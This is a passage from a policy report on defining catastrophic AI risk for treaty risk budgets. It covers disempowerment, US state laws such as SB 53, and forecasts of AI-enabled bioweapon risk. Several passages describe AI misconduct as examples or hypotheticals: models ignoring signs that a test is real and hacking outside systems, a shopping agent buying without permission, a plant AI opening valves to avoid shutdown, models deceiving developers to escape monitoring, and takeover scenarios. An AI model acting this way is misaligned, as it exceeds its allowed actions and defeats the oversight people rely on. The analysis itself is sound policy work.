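| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent harm, notably extinction | About $550 trillion, for illustration | 4 |

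The lower threshold comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the gravest threats to the country. In that assessment, an earthquake or flood became a national-level event if it caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses. For a cyberattack on data, the threshold was $1 billion. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation. To fit such different costs on one graph, they converted them to a score:

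score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, a cost of $1.4 billion scores 62, and each tenfold increase adds about seven points. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence because the published scenarios contained so little detail about persistence. The graph therefore orders the scenarios by cost alone.

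To see how the scheme treats a less severe failure, suppose a company tests whether its AI models can break into computer systems. The company tells the models that they are in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected them to the internet. The models disregard signs that their surroundings are real and break into several outside systems, and one model uploads a malicious package to a public software repository.

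The break-ins would count as Deviation unless the damage exceeded $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues give the same grade to a real case in which a shopping agent bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The break-ins would be more worrying, because the same recklessness in a more capable model could do far greater harm. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early warnings. Under a risk budget, the break-ins would not count as the catastrophe, but forecasters should consider them when estimating its probability.

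Economic cost is a poor measure of disempowerment. Stix and colleagues excluded disempowerment from their study because its nature is uncertain. If they had included Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment, they might have found no economic loss, because the economy would be growing while people lost their influence over it. Humanity could permanently give up control of its future, and the outcome could still score below 62. A graded scheme for disempowerment would need a separate measure of persistence, such as the years before people could regain control.

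### One survey question, several meanings

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in existential risk research, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people let the organizers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. People who attend such a meeting usually already think the risks are serious, so their estimates are probably higher than those of experts in general.

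The attendees' comments suggest that they interpreted the question in different ways. One would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor that kept many of those values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought the future might not be bad even then. A fourth found the term hard to define and asked how much control most people have over their own time even now.

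These differences can greatly change an answer. Suppose an attendee sees an 8% chance of extinction, a 10% chance that AI systems rule and discard human values, and a 15% chance that they rule and respect them. If any loss of control counts as disempowerment, the attendee should answer 33%. If human values must also disappear, the answer is 18%. The same beliefs would therefore exceed a 25% ceiling only under the first definition.

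The question also leaves unclear whether rule by a few people would count. Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to take over, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. But a world dictator is human, so a literal reader could say that humans had kept their power. Researchers would learn more by asking about each outcome separately, as Paul Christiano did when he gave different probabilities for an AI takeover and for a future that humanity has irreversibly damaged.

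### Four hard cases

The attendees' comments suggest at least three meanings of disempowerment. It could mean that no human has the final say, that most people have no say, or that the future no longer reflects human values. Whether each of four cases counts as disempowerment depends on which meaning is used.

| Case | No human has the final say | Most people have no say | The future no longer reflects human values |
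|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent AI guardians whom nobody can dismiss | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| AI successors whom people chose | Counts after the handover | Counts after the handover | Does not count, if they share human values |
| A worldwide human dictatorship | Does not count | Counts | Depends on the dictators |
| Citizens who have little power today | Does not count | Arguably counts already | Does not count |

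Whether the guardians permanently disempower people depends on whether people could really dismiss them. Patients hand decisions to surgeons without losing control of their lives, because they can leave the hospital afterwards. But people might keep a legal right to switch off the guardians and never dare to use it, because farms, hospitals and power stations would stop working. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an extreme scenario of this kind to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Bostrom suggests that permanently preventing humans from transforming their own nature could itself be an existential catastrophe, so even guardians who kept everyone healthy, happy and exactly as they are now might cause one.

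Choosing a successor raises the question of whether people can use their power to give it up. Someone who freely signs a contract of lifelong servitude may never be free to choose again. A treaty could require that every later generation be able to reverse the handover. But this would forbid any successor that people could not overrule, no matter how wise it was or how many people wanted it.

The dictatorship is hard to classify because it might end. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be an extremely horrible event but not an existential catastrophe, because humanity could eventually recover. A 200-year empire would probably not qualify under his 2013 account, which calls a delay of even several million years "brief" compared with the length of the possible future. But nobody alive when such an empire began would live to see it fall. Bostrom also noted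 in 2002 that if what matters most is the chance of people now alive to reach a much better future, even an eighty-year delay could be a major existential catastrophe. How long a loss must last to count therefore depends partly on whose future the budget is meant to protect.

Even people who never had much power could lose influence to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even an autocrat needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can stop cooperating. For people who have no vote, AI could remove this last source of influence. A definition based on influence would cover that loss, but one based on democratic rights would not. But a risk budget that only prevents people from losing power does nothing for those who have too little of it now. They could reasonably object to treating the present distribution of power as the standard.

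### When is a loss permanent?

Nobody could tell at the start whether a loss of power was permanent. Ten years after a takeover, people would know only that they had not yet regained it. Even a very stable regime might fall eventually. If it had a 1% chance of falling each year, it would have about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of lasting 200 years and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000. A regime could last forever only if its yearly chance of falling kept shrinking toward zero. AI might make this possible, because AI rulers need not age and could watch everyone at once, but there is no precedent to judge by.

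One reply is to count the loss as permanent after a fixed period without recovery, such as fifty years. This would give forecasters a clear event to predict, but it would be weak evidence that the loss was truly permanent. Suppose that when a regime takes power, forecasters think it equally likely to be permanent or to have a 1% chance of falling each year. If it survives for fifty years, the probability that it is permanent becomes:

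0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 62%

After fifty years, then, the forecasters have moved only from 50% to 62%. After 200 years they would have reached 88%.

Perhaps drafters should drop the permanence requirement and limit the probability that humanity loses power for at least fifty years. Fifty years without power would be a catastrophe for the people who lived through them, whatever happened afterwards. This event is broader than permanent disempowerment, so the limit on its probability would need to be higher. Drafters would also need to date the event from the start of the loss. Otherwise a takeover in 2045 would fall outside a budget that ended in 2050, because nobody could confirm until 2095 that the loss had lasted fifty years.

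Another reply is to list the powers that people must not lose. The list might include the ability to shut down major AI systems, command the armed forces, replace the government, change the law and decide how to use land and energy. The catastrophe would occur if people across the world lost, say, three of these powers for ten years. Officials could check some of the powers directly, for instance by practising a shutdown.

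But people can keep a formal power after it has stopped giving them real influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might still vote and politicians might still pass laws, while relying on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says. To measure actual influence, they suggest tracking the share of GDP that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. They don't say how far these measures could rise before people lost too much influence. If a treaty limited any of them, companies and governments might also find ways to stay under the limit without giving people more control.

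### Is disempowerment always bad?

Bostrom concedes that the concept of existential risk partly depends on values. Observers with different ethical views could in principle agree that humanity had died out or stopped advancing, but to say that it had made poor use of mature technology, they would have to decide which uses were good. Someone who cares only about well-being might welcome kind AI guardians, while someone who values self-government for its own sake would see them as a disaster. If a treaty used the phrase "existential catastrophe", this disagreement would affect every estimate its parties made of the risk.

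Drafters could make the limit cover only outcomes that almost everyone rejects. Bostrom's example is a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem, surrounded by powerful technology that nobody uses. Restricting the limit this way would secure wide agreement but leave out most of the cases that make disempowerment a separate concern.

Bostrom's argument from moral uncertainty is a more promising reply. People may be badly mistaken about what makes a future good, so they have reason to preserve their ability to learn and change course. If they handed power to AI guardians and later discovered that the guardians had the wrong values, they could not correct the mistake. A treaty could therefore define the catastrophe as a loss of power, without saying which future is best. This definition would class some futures that turned out well as catastrophes, but nobody could know in advance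 which ones.

The argument depends on people being better placed than AI systems to notice and correct mistakes. Bostrom hopes for a humanity with more knowledge, better cooperation and uncorrupted values, not for human power in just any form. Someone who expected human governments to start a nuclear war might think it safer to transfer power to AI. Defenders of the limit can reply that people could still transfer power later, once they had better evidence about the AI systems, but could not undo a transfer made too soon. This reply is persuasive as long as waiting is not very dangerous.

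### Applying the five tests

A disempowerment budget would cover more of what people fear from advanced AI than an extinction budget, because it includes takeovers that leave survivors. It would still not cover a war that killed five billion people if the survivors governed themselves afterwards. It might or might not cover a worldwide dictatorship, depending on how the drafters defined disempowerment.

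Even with clearer wording, the probability would be hard to estimate. No group has ever taken permanent control of the whole world, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Researchers can study past coups and the survival of dictatorships, but those regimes all needed human soldiers and officials. For gradual disempowerment, researchers can follow trends in jobs and AI spending, but to turn those trends into a probability they would have to predict how millions of people would react, a step Jedlička finds missing from existing scenarios.

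People would probably recognize a violent takeover by AI systems but might not recognize a gradual one, and Stix and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to say when control was lost. A list of powers would help only if someone tested them regularly. Unlike extinction, disempowerment would leave people alive to record what had happened, although the new rulers might control what they could publish.

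Responsibility is easier to trace when disempowerment is sudden than when it is gradual. In the sudden case, investigators could look for the company that built the AI system, the customers who gave it access to weapons or money, and the people who planned a coup. No single company would cause gradual disempowerment, because each would automate only a small part of the economy for ordinary commercial reasons.

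Governments have a strong common interest in preventing an AI takeover. Stix and colleagues point out that a total loss of control could begin in one country and affect every other, so each state has reason to care what its rivals build. States with very different values could accept a ban on AI systems that nobody can shut down, but they would find it much harder to agree on a limit that also covered disempowerment by other people. An autocratic government would be unlikely to sign a treaty under which citizens must be able to replace their rulers, and democratic governments might see little point in a treaty that allowed a permanent human dictatorship. Smaller countries might add that they would lose control of their own future if one large state used AI to dominate the rest, even if that state remained a democracy at home.

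## Mass-casualty events and deliberate misuse

It is easier to count deaths than to measure how much power people have lost. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that defines catastrophic AI risk partly by the number of people killed or hurt, and some AI companies use similar thresholds in their safety policies. A risk budget could use one of these definitions and limit the probability that AI contributes to, say, more than fifty deaths in one event.

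Calling this candidate "mass-casualty misuse" makes it narrower than it sounds, because the phrase specifies a cause as well as a size. Suppose toxic gas escapes from a chemical plant and kills 80 people. Terrorists may have used an AI model to plan the release, the AI system that runs the plant may have misread a sensor, or that system may have opened the valves on purpose to keep the staff from shutting it down. A budget for mass-casualty events would count all three cases, but a budget for mass-casualty misuse would count only the terrorist attack.

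Misuse can be of any size, so drafters who want to limit it also need a severity threshold. If they limit deaths instead, they need a reason to exclude any cause. They might argue that different causes call for different precautions. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, but that won't prevent a sensor from failing. This is a good reason to write separate safety rules for each cause, but a weak reason not to count some of the deaths.

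### California's definition, clause by clause

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" using a severity threshold, a causal test and a list of AI behaviours. A harm must satisfy all three parts of the definition.

The severity threshold is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that blinded 51 people and killed no one would qualify. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that a fall in share prices does not count as lost property. If AI set off a market panic that wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars in share value, those losses would not meet the threshold. The harm must also arise from "a single incident", which the law does not define.

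Under the causal test, the developer's work on the model, including storing and using it, must "materially contribute" to the harm. This seems looser than the but-for test, since help can be material even if the attackers would have found another way. The law doesn't specify how large the contribution has to be.

The model must also be a "frontier model", trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The committee describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, the system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. If a specialized system like this fell below the computing threshold, deaths from its designs would not count, however many there were. The legislature noted in the law that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it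 might then need to legislate again.

Finally, the model must have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

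This list may exclude more events than the casualty threshold does. If a model helped someone build a truck bomb that killed 300 people, the attack would not count, because the bomb is a conventional weapon and a person was in charge throughout. The misread sensor at the chemical plant would not count either, because an unintentional error is neither murder nor assault and the system had not evaded anyone's control. SB 53 therefore covers some misuse and some harm by AI acting alone, but few ordinary accidents.

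The law also excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. It does not cover harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. According to the committee, the exemptions for public information, share prices and lawful federal activity were among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

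The mention of foundation models means a company cannot defend its model's answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one. It is less clear whether the defense would work once someone has posted a model's answer on an ordinary website.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature at first chose a higher casualty threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. But the bill was broader than SB 53 in several ways. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. The bill also covered a model's unsupervised conduct if the same conduct by a person would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence, so a sufficiently careless error at the chemical plant might have counted if it had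 killed 100 people.

The bill set a stricter test when a person used a model to hurt others. That harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a better design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition, including its exclusions. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that the amendment removed the conditions about a "substantial factor"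 and a "probable consequence". The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 51, but an accident caused by gross negligence no longer counted. The number of deaths a definition requires is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to how much it covers.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act uses the same threshold, behaviours and exclusions, and adds a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028, which neither of the other states requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

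The European Union has no casualty threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk", which means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products and services built on those models. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes, the concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. CSET explains that companies must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

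The Code is meant to make companies look for dangers that lawmakers may not have thought of, so its breadth is useful. The same breadth would be a problem in a risk budget, because two forecasters could agree on everything that will happen in the next ten years and still disagree about whether any of it counts as a "significant impact".

### Harm levels in company policies

Companies' frontier safety frameworks, which explain how each company manages catastrophic risk, vary even more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve of them. The company rows below show the frameworks as that study found them in 2025.

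| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Money | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Single incident; one of three listed behaviours |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Weapons of the listed kinds, or unsupervised conduct that would be a crime |
| EU Code of Practice | No number | No number | Risk specific to the most capable models and able to spread widely |
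| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Defines "severe harm" |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| Meta | No number | No number | Named outcomes, such as widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud |
| Google DeepMind | No number | No number | "Severe harm", left undefined |

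An attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. Meta's list could include widespread fraud that caused no deaths. xAI had set no threshold for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues the wrong goals, because it regarded its work on that risk as exploratory.

The pairs of numbers also imply different exchange rates between lives and money. The state laws set the threshold at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which comes to $20 million per casualty. The survey of 272 experts gave a million deaths or $100 billion as examples of a catastrophic outcome, which comes to $100,000 per death. Drafters may not have meant the two halves of a threshold to be equally bad, but the ratio still affects which events count. Where the money threshold is relatively low, expensive cyberattacks could take up most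 of a budget for "mass-casualty" events.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

None of these thresholds limits how probable a catastrophe may be. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents. The definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers these documents must cover, but it doesn't set a probability at which the developer must stop. If one developer estimated the annual chance of 51 deaths at 3% and another estimated it at 0.5%, both could release their models, provided they met the law's other requirements.

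New York's 2025 bill came closer to setting a ceiling on risk. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It did not specify how much risk was unreasonable, and the amended act dropped the prohibition.

A large developer could still give a numerical limit some legal force by including it in its own framework, because California and New York can fine large developers that break their frameworks. But none of the twelve frameworks contained such a limit.

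To turn SB 53's definition into a bounded event, drafters would have to remove the words "foreseeable and material risk" and keep the description of harm that follows. Forecasters could then estimate the probability of that harm. Drafters would also need to add a time period and a ceiling, which the law lacks.

### Forecasting an engineered epidemic

Researchers have already made forecasts of this kind for biological attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of how large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, might change the risk of such attacks. The forecasts came from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

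The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised the estimate for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a given capability by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments. In another, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus.

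| Scenario | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards included measures against "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into giving forbidden help, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, these safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the scenario also assumed that frontier models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections, and that all major economies would require screening. A single country that required neither could undo much of the benefit.

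Most participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. If a budget had capped the risk of such epidemics at 1% per year, the median expert's unconditional forecast would have been below the cap, but the forecast that assumed this capability would have exceeded it. The experts had misjudged how fast AI would improve, so their estimate was out of date within months.

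The capability itself may not account for the whole increase from 0.3% to 1.5%. A forecaster who is told that AI will pass a hard test years early may also expect it to do other dangerous things soon, and raise the forecast for that reason. The figures also rest on judgement, since no one has a record of correct predictions about engineered epidemics. They are still more useful for drafting a limit than most estimates of AI risk, because they refer to an event with a specified size, cause and date, and because the participants also estimated how much particular precautions would help.

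The study counted every epidemic that people caused, with or without AI, and measured AI's effect by comparing forecasts. Participants therefore didn't have to decide whether a chatbot had materially contributed to a particular attack.

### Breaches, an air strike and an attacker with textbooks

Suppose criminals use AI to break into 2,000 companies in a year and cause $1 million in damage to each. The $2 billion total is twice SB 53's threshold, but SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident. A court might treat the break-ins as one incident if a single gang ran them all with the same software, but that would be much harder if 300 unrelated gangs were involved. SB 53 would exclude the break-ins anyway if the criminals supervised the model as it worked. New York's 2025 bill had no single-incident rule, so the losses might have been counted together, but the model would still have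 needed to act without meaningful human intervention. The EU Code could cover the break-ins in either case because it addresses harm that spreads.

To deal with this case, a treaty could count losses together if they came from the same model, vulnerability or group within a fixed number of months. Adding up small harms makes sense when they share a cause that could suddenly get worse, such as one flaw in widely used software. Drafters could instead limit the total harm in a year, but that total can grow large without anything that people would call a catastrophe. Road crashes, for example, kill more than a million people a year worldwide, almost all of them a few at a time.

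If the US armed forces use a frontier model to choose targets for a lawful strike, an officer approves the list, and the strike kills 200 people, SB 53 excludes the deaths as lawful federal activity. This exemption also affects who appears responsible for AI risk. Even without the exemption, the strike would not count, because the officer supervised the model and the weapons were conventional. The exemption covers only the US federal government, so it would not apply if another country's forces carried out the same strike.

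A global budget could not copy that clause as it stands. If every state exempted its own lawful acts, each would judge for itself whether a strike was lawful, and a war in which AI directed the killing of a million people might never count. But if the treaty counted all military deaths, governments would have to report their use of AI in war, which few would accept. Drafters might exempt strikes that humans approve one by one but count deaths from weapons that select targets on their own. States would then have an incentive to let an officer approve long lists of targets without reading them.

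The third case is an attacker who could have succeeded without AI, such as a trained microbiologist who asks a model for help and then releases a pathogen that kills 5,000 people. If the model only repeated textbook material, SB 53's exclusion for public information probably applies. If it solved a problem that had held up the work for months, it probably contributed materially, even though the microbiologist might have solved it eventually. A strict but-for test could exclude the attack either way.

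The choice between these tests can distort a count over time. Suppose skilled attackers carry out four such attacks every decade, and all of them begin to use AI for routine help. Under a loose test, the number of AI catastrophes per decade rises from zero to four, although nobody is in more danger. Under a strict test, the number stays at zero, but the test might also miss an attack that AI brought forward by ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's method does better here because it would show no increase unless the total number of attacks changed. However, it works only when someone can estimate how often that kind of harm would occur without AI.

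### The argument for counting smaller events

Supporters of a low threshold can argue that people learn from events they can count. Suppose a budget allows an average of one AI event with more than 50 deaths per year worldwide, and twelve occur in five years. If the true rate were one per year and the events were independent, the chance of seeing twelve or more would be about 0.5%, so governments would have strong evidence that the world had exceeded the limit. They could also check forecasters' predictions against the record and give more weight to the most accurate ones. Forecasters were already making predictions about AI events with 50 deaths in 2026.

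The risk of rarer events can't be estimated well by counting them over a decade. If the yearly risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is about 97%. If the yearly risk is 1.5%, the chance is still about 86%, so ten years without one would hardly help anyone decide which figure was right. Counting events is therefore useful for low thresholds, but it stops being useful well before the severity reaches that of a global catastrophe.

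Existing rules already require some of the reporting needed to count incidents. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Under the EU Code, companies must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

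For frequent events, the budget would have to limit a rate instead of a probability. If three such events happen per year on average, the chance of at least one in a year is about 95%. If the rate doubles to six, that chance rises only to 99.8%, so a limit on it would barely reflect the doubled danger.

Low thresholds would also help with larger dangers if the number of small events predicted the number of large ones. In some kinds of disaster, events become rarer in a regular way as they get bigger. A simple version of this pattern is:

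rate of events killing at least N people = C ÷ N<sup>a</sup>

In the formula, *C* sets the overall frequency of events and *a* sets how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. Suppose one AI event per year kills at least 50 people. An event that kills at least 100,000 is at least 2,000 times as large. If *a* is 1, such events happen about once every 2,000 years. If *a* is 0.5, they happen about once every 45 years. A few years of data on small events would not be enough to estimate *a* precisely, and the formula assumes that small and large events arise in the same way.

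### Why a low accident rate can mislead

A similar assumption has proved wrong in industrial safety. In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had wrongly taken its falling rates of personal injury as a sign that it was controlling the risk of explosions and leaks.

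Slips, falls and cut hands have different causes from explosions, so a manager can reduce them with better boots and handrails while alarms go unrepaired. The panel's finding is consistent with small events predicting large ones, but only if they are part of the same causal chain. For example, a minor leak from a worn valve is evidence about the next major leak.

The same problem could arise with AI. Most events above a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion might be thefts and cyberattacks. Their number could fall because banks improved their defences, even as models became better at helping people make pathogens or at evading their developers' control. Under the budget, the world would appear to be doing better if counted events fell from ten per year to five, even if the yearly chance of an epidemic that killed a million people rose from 0.1% to 0.5%.

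A better early warning would come from near misses on the path to the disaster itself, such as a model that gives a stranger working instructions for a pathogen, or a thief who copies a dangerous model and is caught before using it. The EU Code requires companies to consider near misses when they identify risks. American legislators, by contrast, narrowed their bills to exclude some near misses. New York's 2025 bill would have required a report when someone stole a frontier model, if the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act, like SB 53, requires one only if the theft results in death or injury. The Assembly committee lists the same restriction among the changes that narrowed California's bill. Developers must still report one important precursor, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to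 provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Counting small events is therefore useful mainly as a supplement. Countries could agree by treaty to cap the rate of these events, because the deaths matter in themselves, and to collect reports of near misses to improve estimates of larger disasters. They should not conclude from fewer small events that a pandemic or an AI takeover has become less likely.

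### How a mass-casualty budget would perform

A limit on events that kill more than fifty people would cover terrorist attacks, violent AI takeovers and extinction, provided it had no upper bound on severity and did not require a particular cause. It would miss a takeover without casualties. SB 53 includes models that evade control, but only if the deaths, injuries or property losses reach the required scale. Smaller events would probably be far more common, so they would make up most of the measured risk, and the dangers that worry people most would have little effect on whether the world met its limit.

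Forecasters could estimate the rate of smaller events more accurately than the probability of extinction or disempowerment, and their estimates would improve as events occurred. They would still have to allow for new capabilities, which made the epidemic study's main assumption about progress out of date within months.

Officials can count deaths, but they may struggle to establish that AI played a part. An attacker may have deleted their conversations with a model, or run a downloaded one on a private computer that kept no record. Other governments would also find it hard to check a state's count. California, for example, exempts AI incident reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymized totals, partly to protect trade secrets and security. A treaty would need inspectors who could see the original reports.

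When the evidence survives, a mass-casualty attack is easier to trace than gradual disempowerment. Investigators can look for the person who planned the attack, the model that helped and the company that released it. They may find several of each, since an attacker could plan with one company's model and write software with another's. New York's law lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which will be true in most cases of misuse.

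Governments with very different values all want to prevent terrorists from acquiring biological weapons, so an agreement on large-scale misuse may be the easiest to reach. A threshold of fifty deaths would be harder to accept because it would open many domestic accidents to foreign inspection, and states at war would object to any rule that counted their own attacks. Raising the threshold to a million deaths would remove most of these disputes, but the events would be too rare for a count to be useful.

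## Global catastrophe short of extinction

Raising the threshold to a million deaths would turn a limit on mass-casualty events into a limit on global catastrophe. A global catastrophe is very large harm across the world from which humanity could recover. Researchers disagree about how large the harm must be. ÓhÉigeartaigh found no single precise definition in 2025, and commonly used thresholds range from one million deaths to more than 800 million.

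### How large is a global catastrophe?

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used "global catastrophic risk" loosely for a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They excluded an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, but included an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, even if it spared some region of the world. They left the range in between vague because they saw no need for a precise cut-off. That was reasonable in the introduction to a book of essays, but a risk budget can't leave this range undefined, because its upper figures are a thousand times its lower ones.

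Later writers turned the upper reference point into a threshold. RAND quotes a paper submitted to the UN's disaster agency that defines a global catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. In the paper, global catastrophes are events from which humanity is expected to recover, yet they also include extinction. Treaty drafters would have to choose whether to include extinction, and they should include it by setting no maximum severity.

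In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress defined global catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold. The definition, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The act requires officials to assess such dangers and report to Congress every ten years. They don't need a threshold for this because they can include a danger even when they are unsure whether it is large enough.

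Forecasters need to define a catastrophe so that they know what they are predicting. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as the tournament's lead author explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. That would be about 820 million people today. A Swedish foundation's 2016 report also used a tenth of the population but, according to ScienceAlert, included events with "a comparable impact". Almost no known disaster has killed a tenth of the world's population. According to HuffPost, the 1918 influenza killed up to one in twenty people, while the Black Death and the sixth-century plague may each have killed closer to one in six.

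Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, defined the term by long-term effects instead of deaths. Its definition, which GiveWell quotes, covers anything that could worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. This definition explains why the size of a catastrophe matters, but people would again have to forecast the distant future before they could say whether a catastrophe had happened.

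*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey of 272 experts, sets the lowest threshold. Its scoring guide counts an outcome as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilization. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

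Most of the following cases meet some of the definitions but not others. The first is a hypothetical epidemic that a terrorist group starts with the help of an AI model.

| Case | 2008 reference points | US law | A tenth of humanity in five years | 2026 Delphi rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic: 600,000 deaths, $1 trillion in losses | Unclear | Unclear | Does not count | Counts, because of the money |
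| Cyberattack: no deaths, $200 billion in losses | Unclear | Probably does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| War: 300 million deaths in one year | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| Famine: 50 million deaths a year for 20 years | Counts | Probably counts | Does not count | Counts |

### What a time window does

The tournament counts deaths as part of one catastrophe only if they occur within a five-year period. This window is separate from *T*, the period that a risk budget covers.

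Without such a rule, ordinary causes of death can pass a threshold of 10 million deaths. RAND notes that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, and infers that the definition was meant for new events that begin suddenly. The tournament's rule excludes both diseases more clearly, since together they kill about 150 million people in five years, far fewer than the 820 million it requires.

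But the rule also excludes slow disasters. To meet it, a disaster must kill an average of 164 million people a year over five years. The organizers left climate change out of the tournament because experts advised them that its effects would come too slowly to kill a tenth of humanity in that time. The famine in the table kills a billion people, but too slowly to qualify. If that famine were about to kill a billion people in five years, governments could remove it from the count by delaying the deaths, even if they saved no one in the end.

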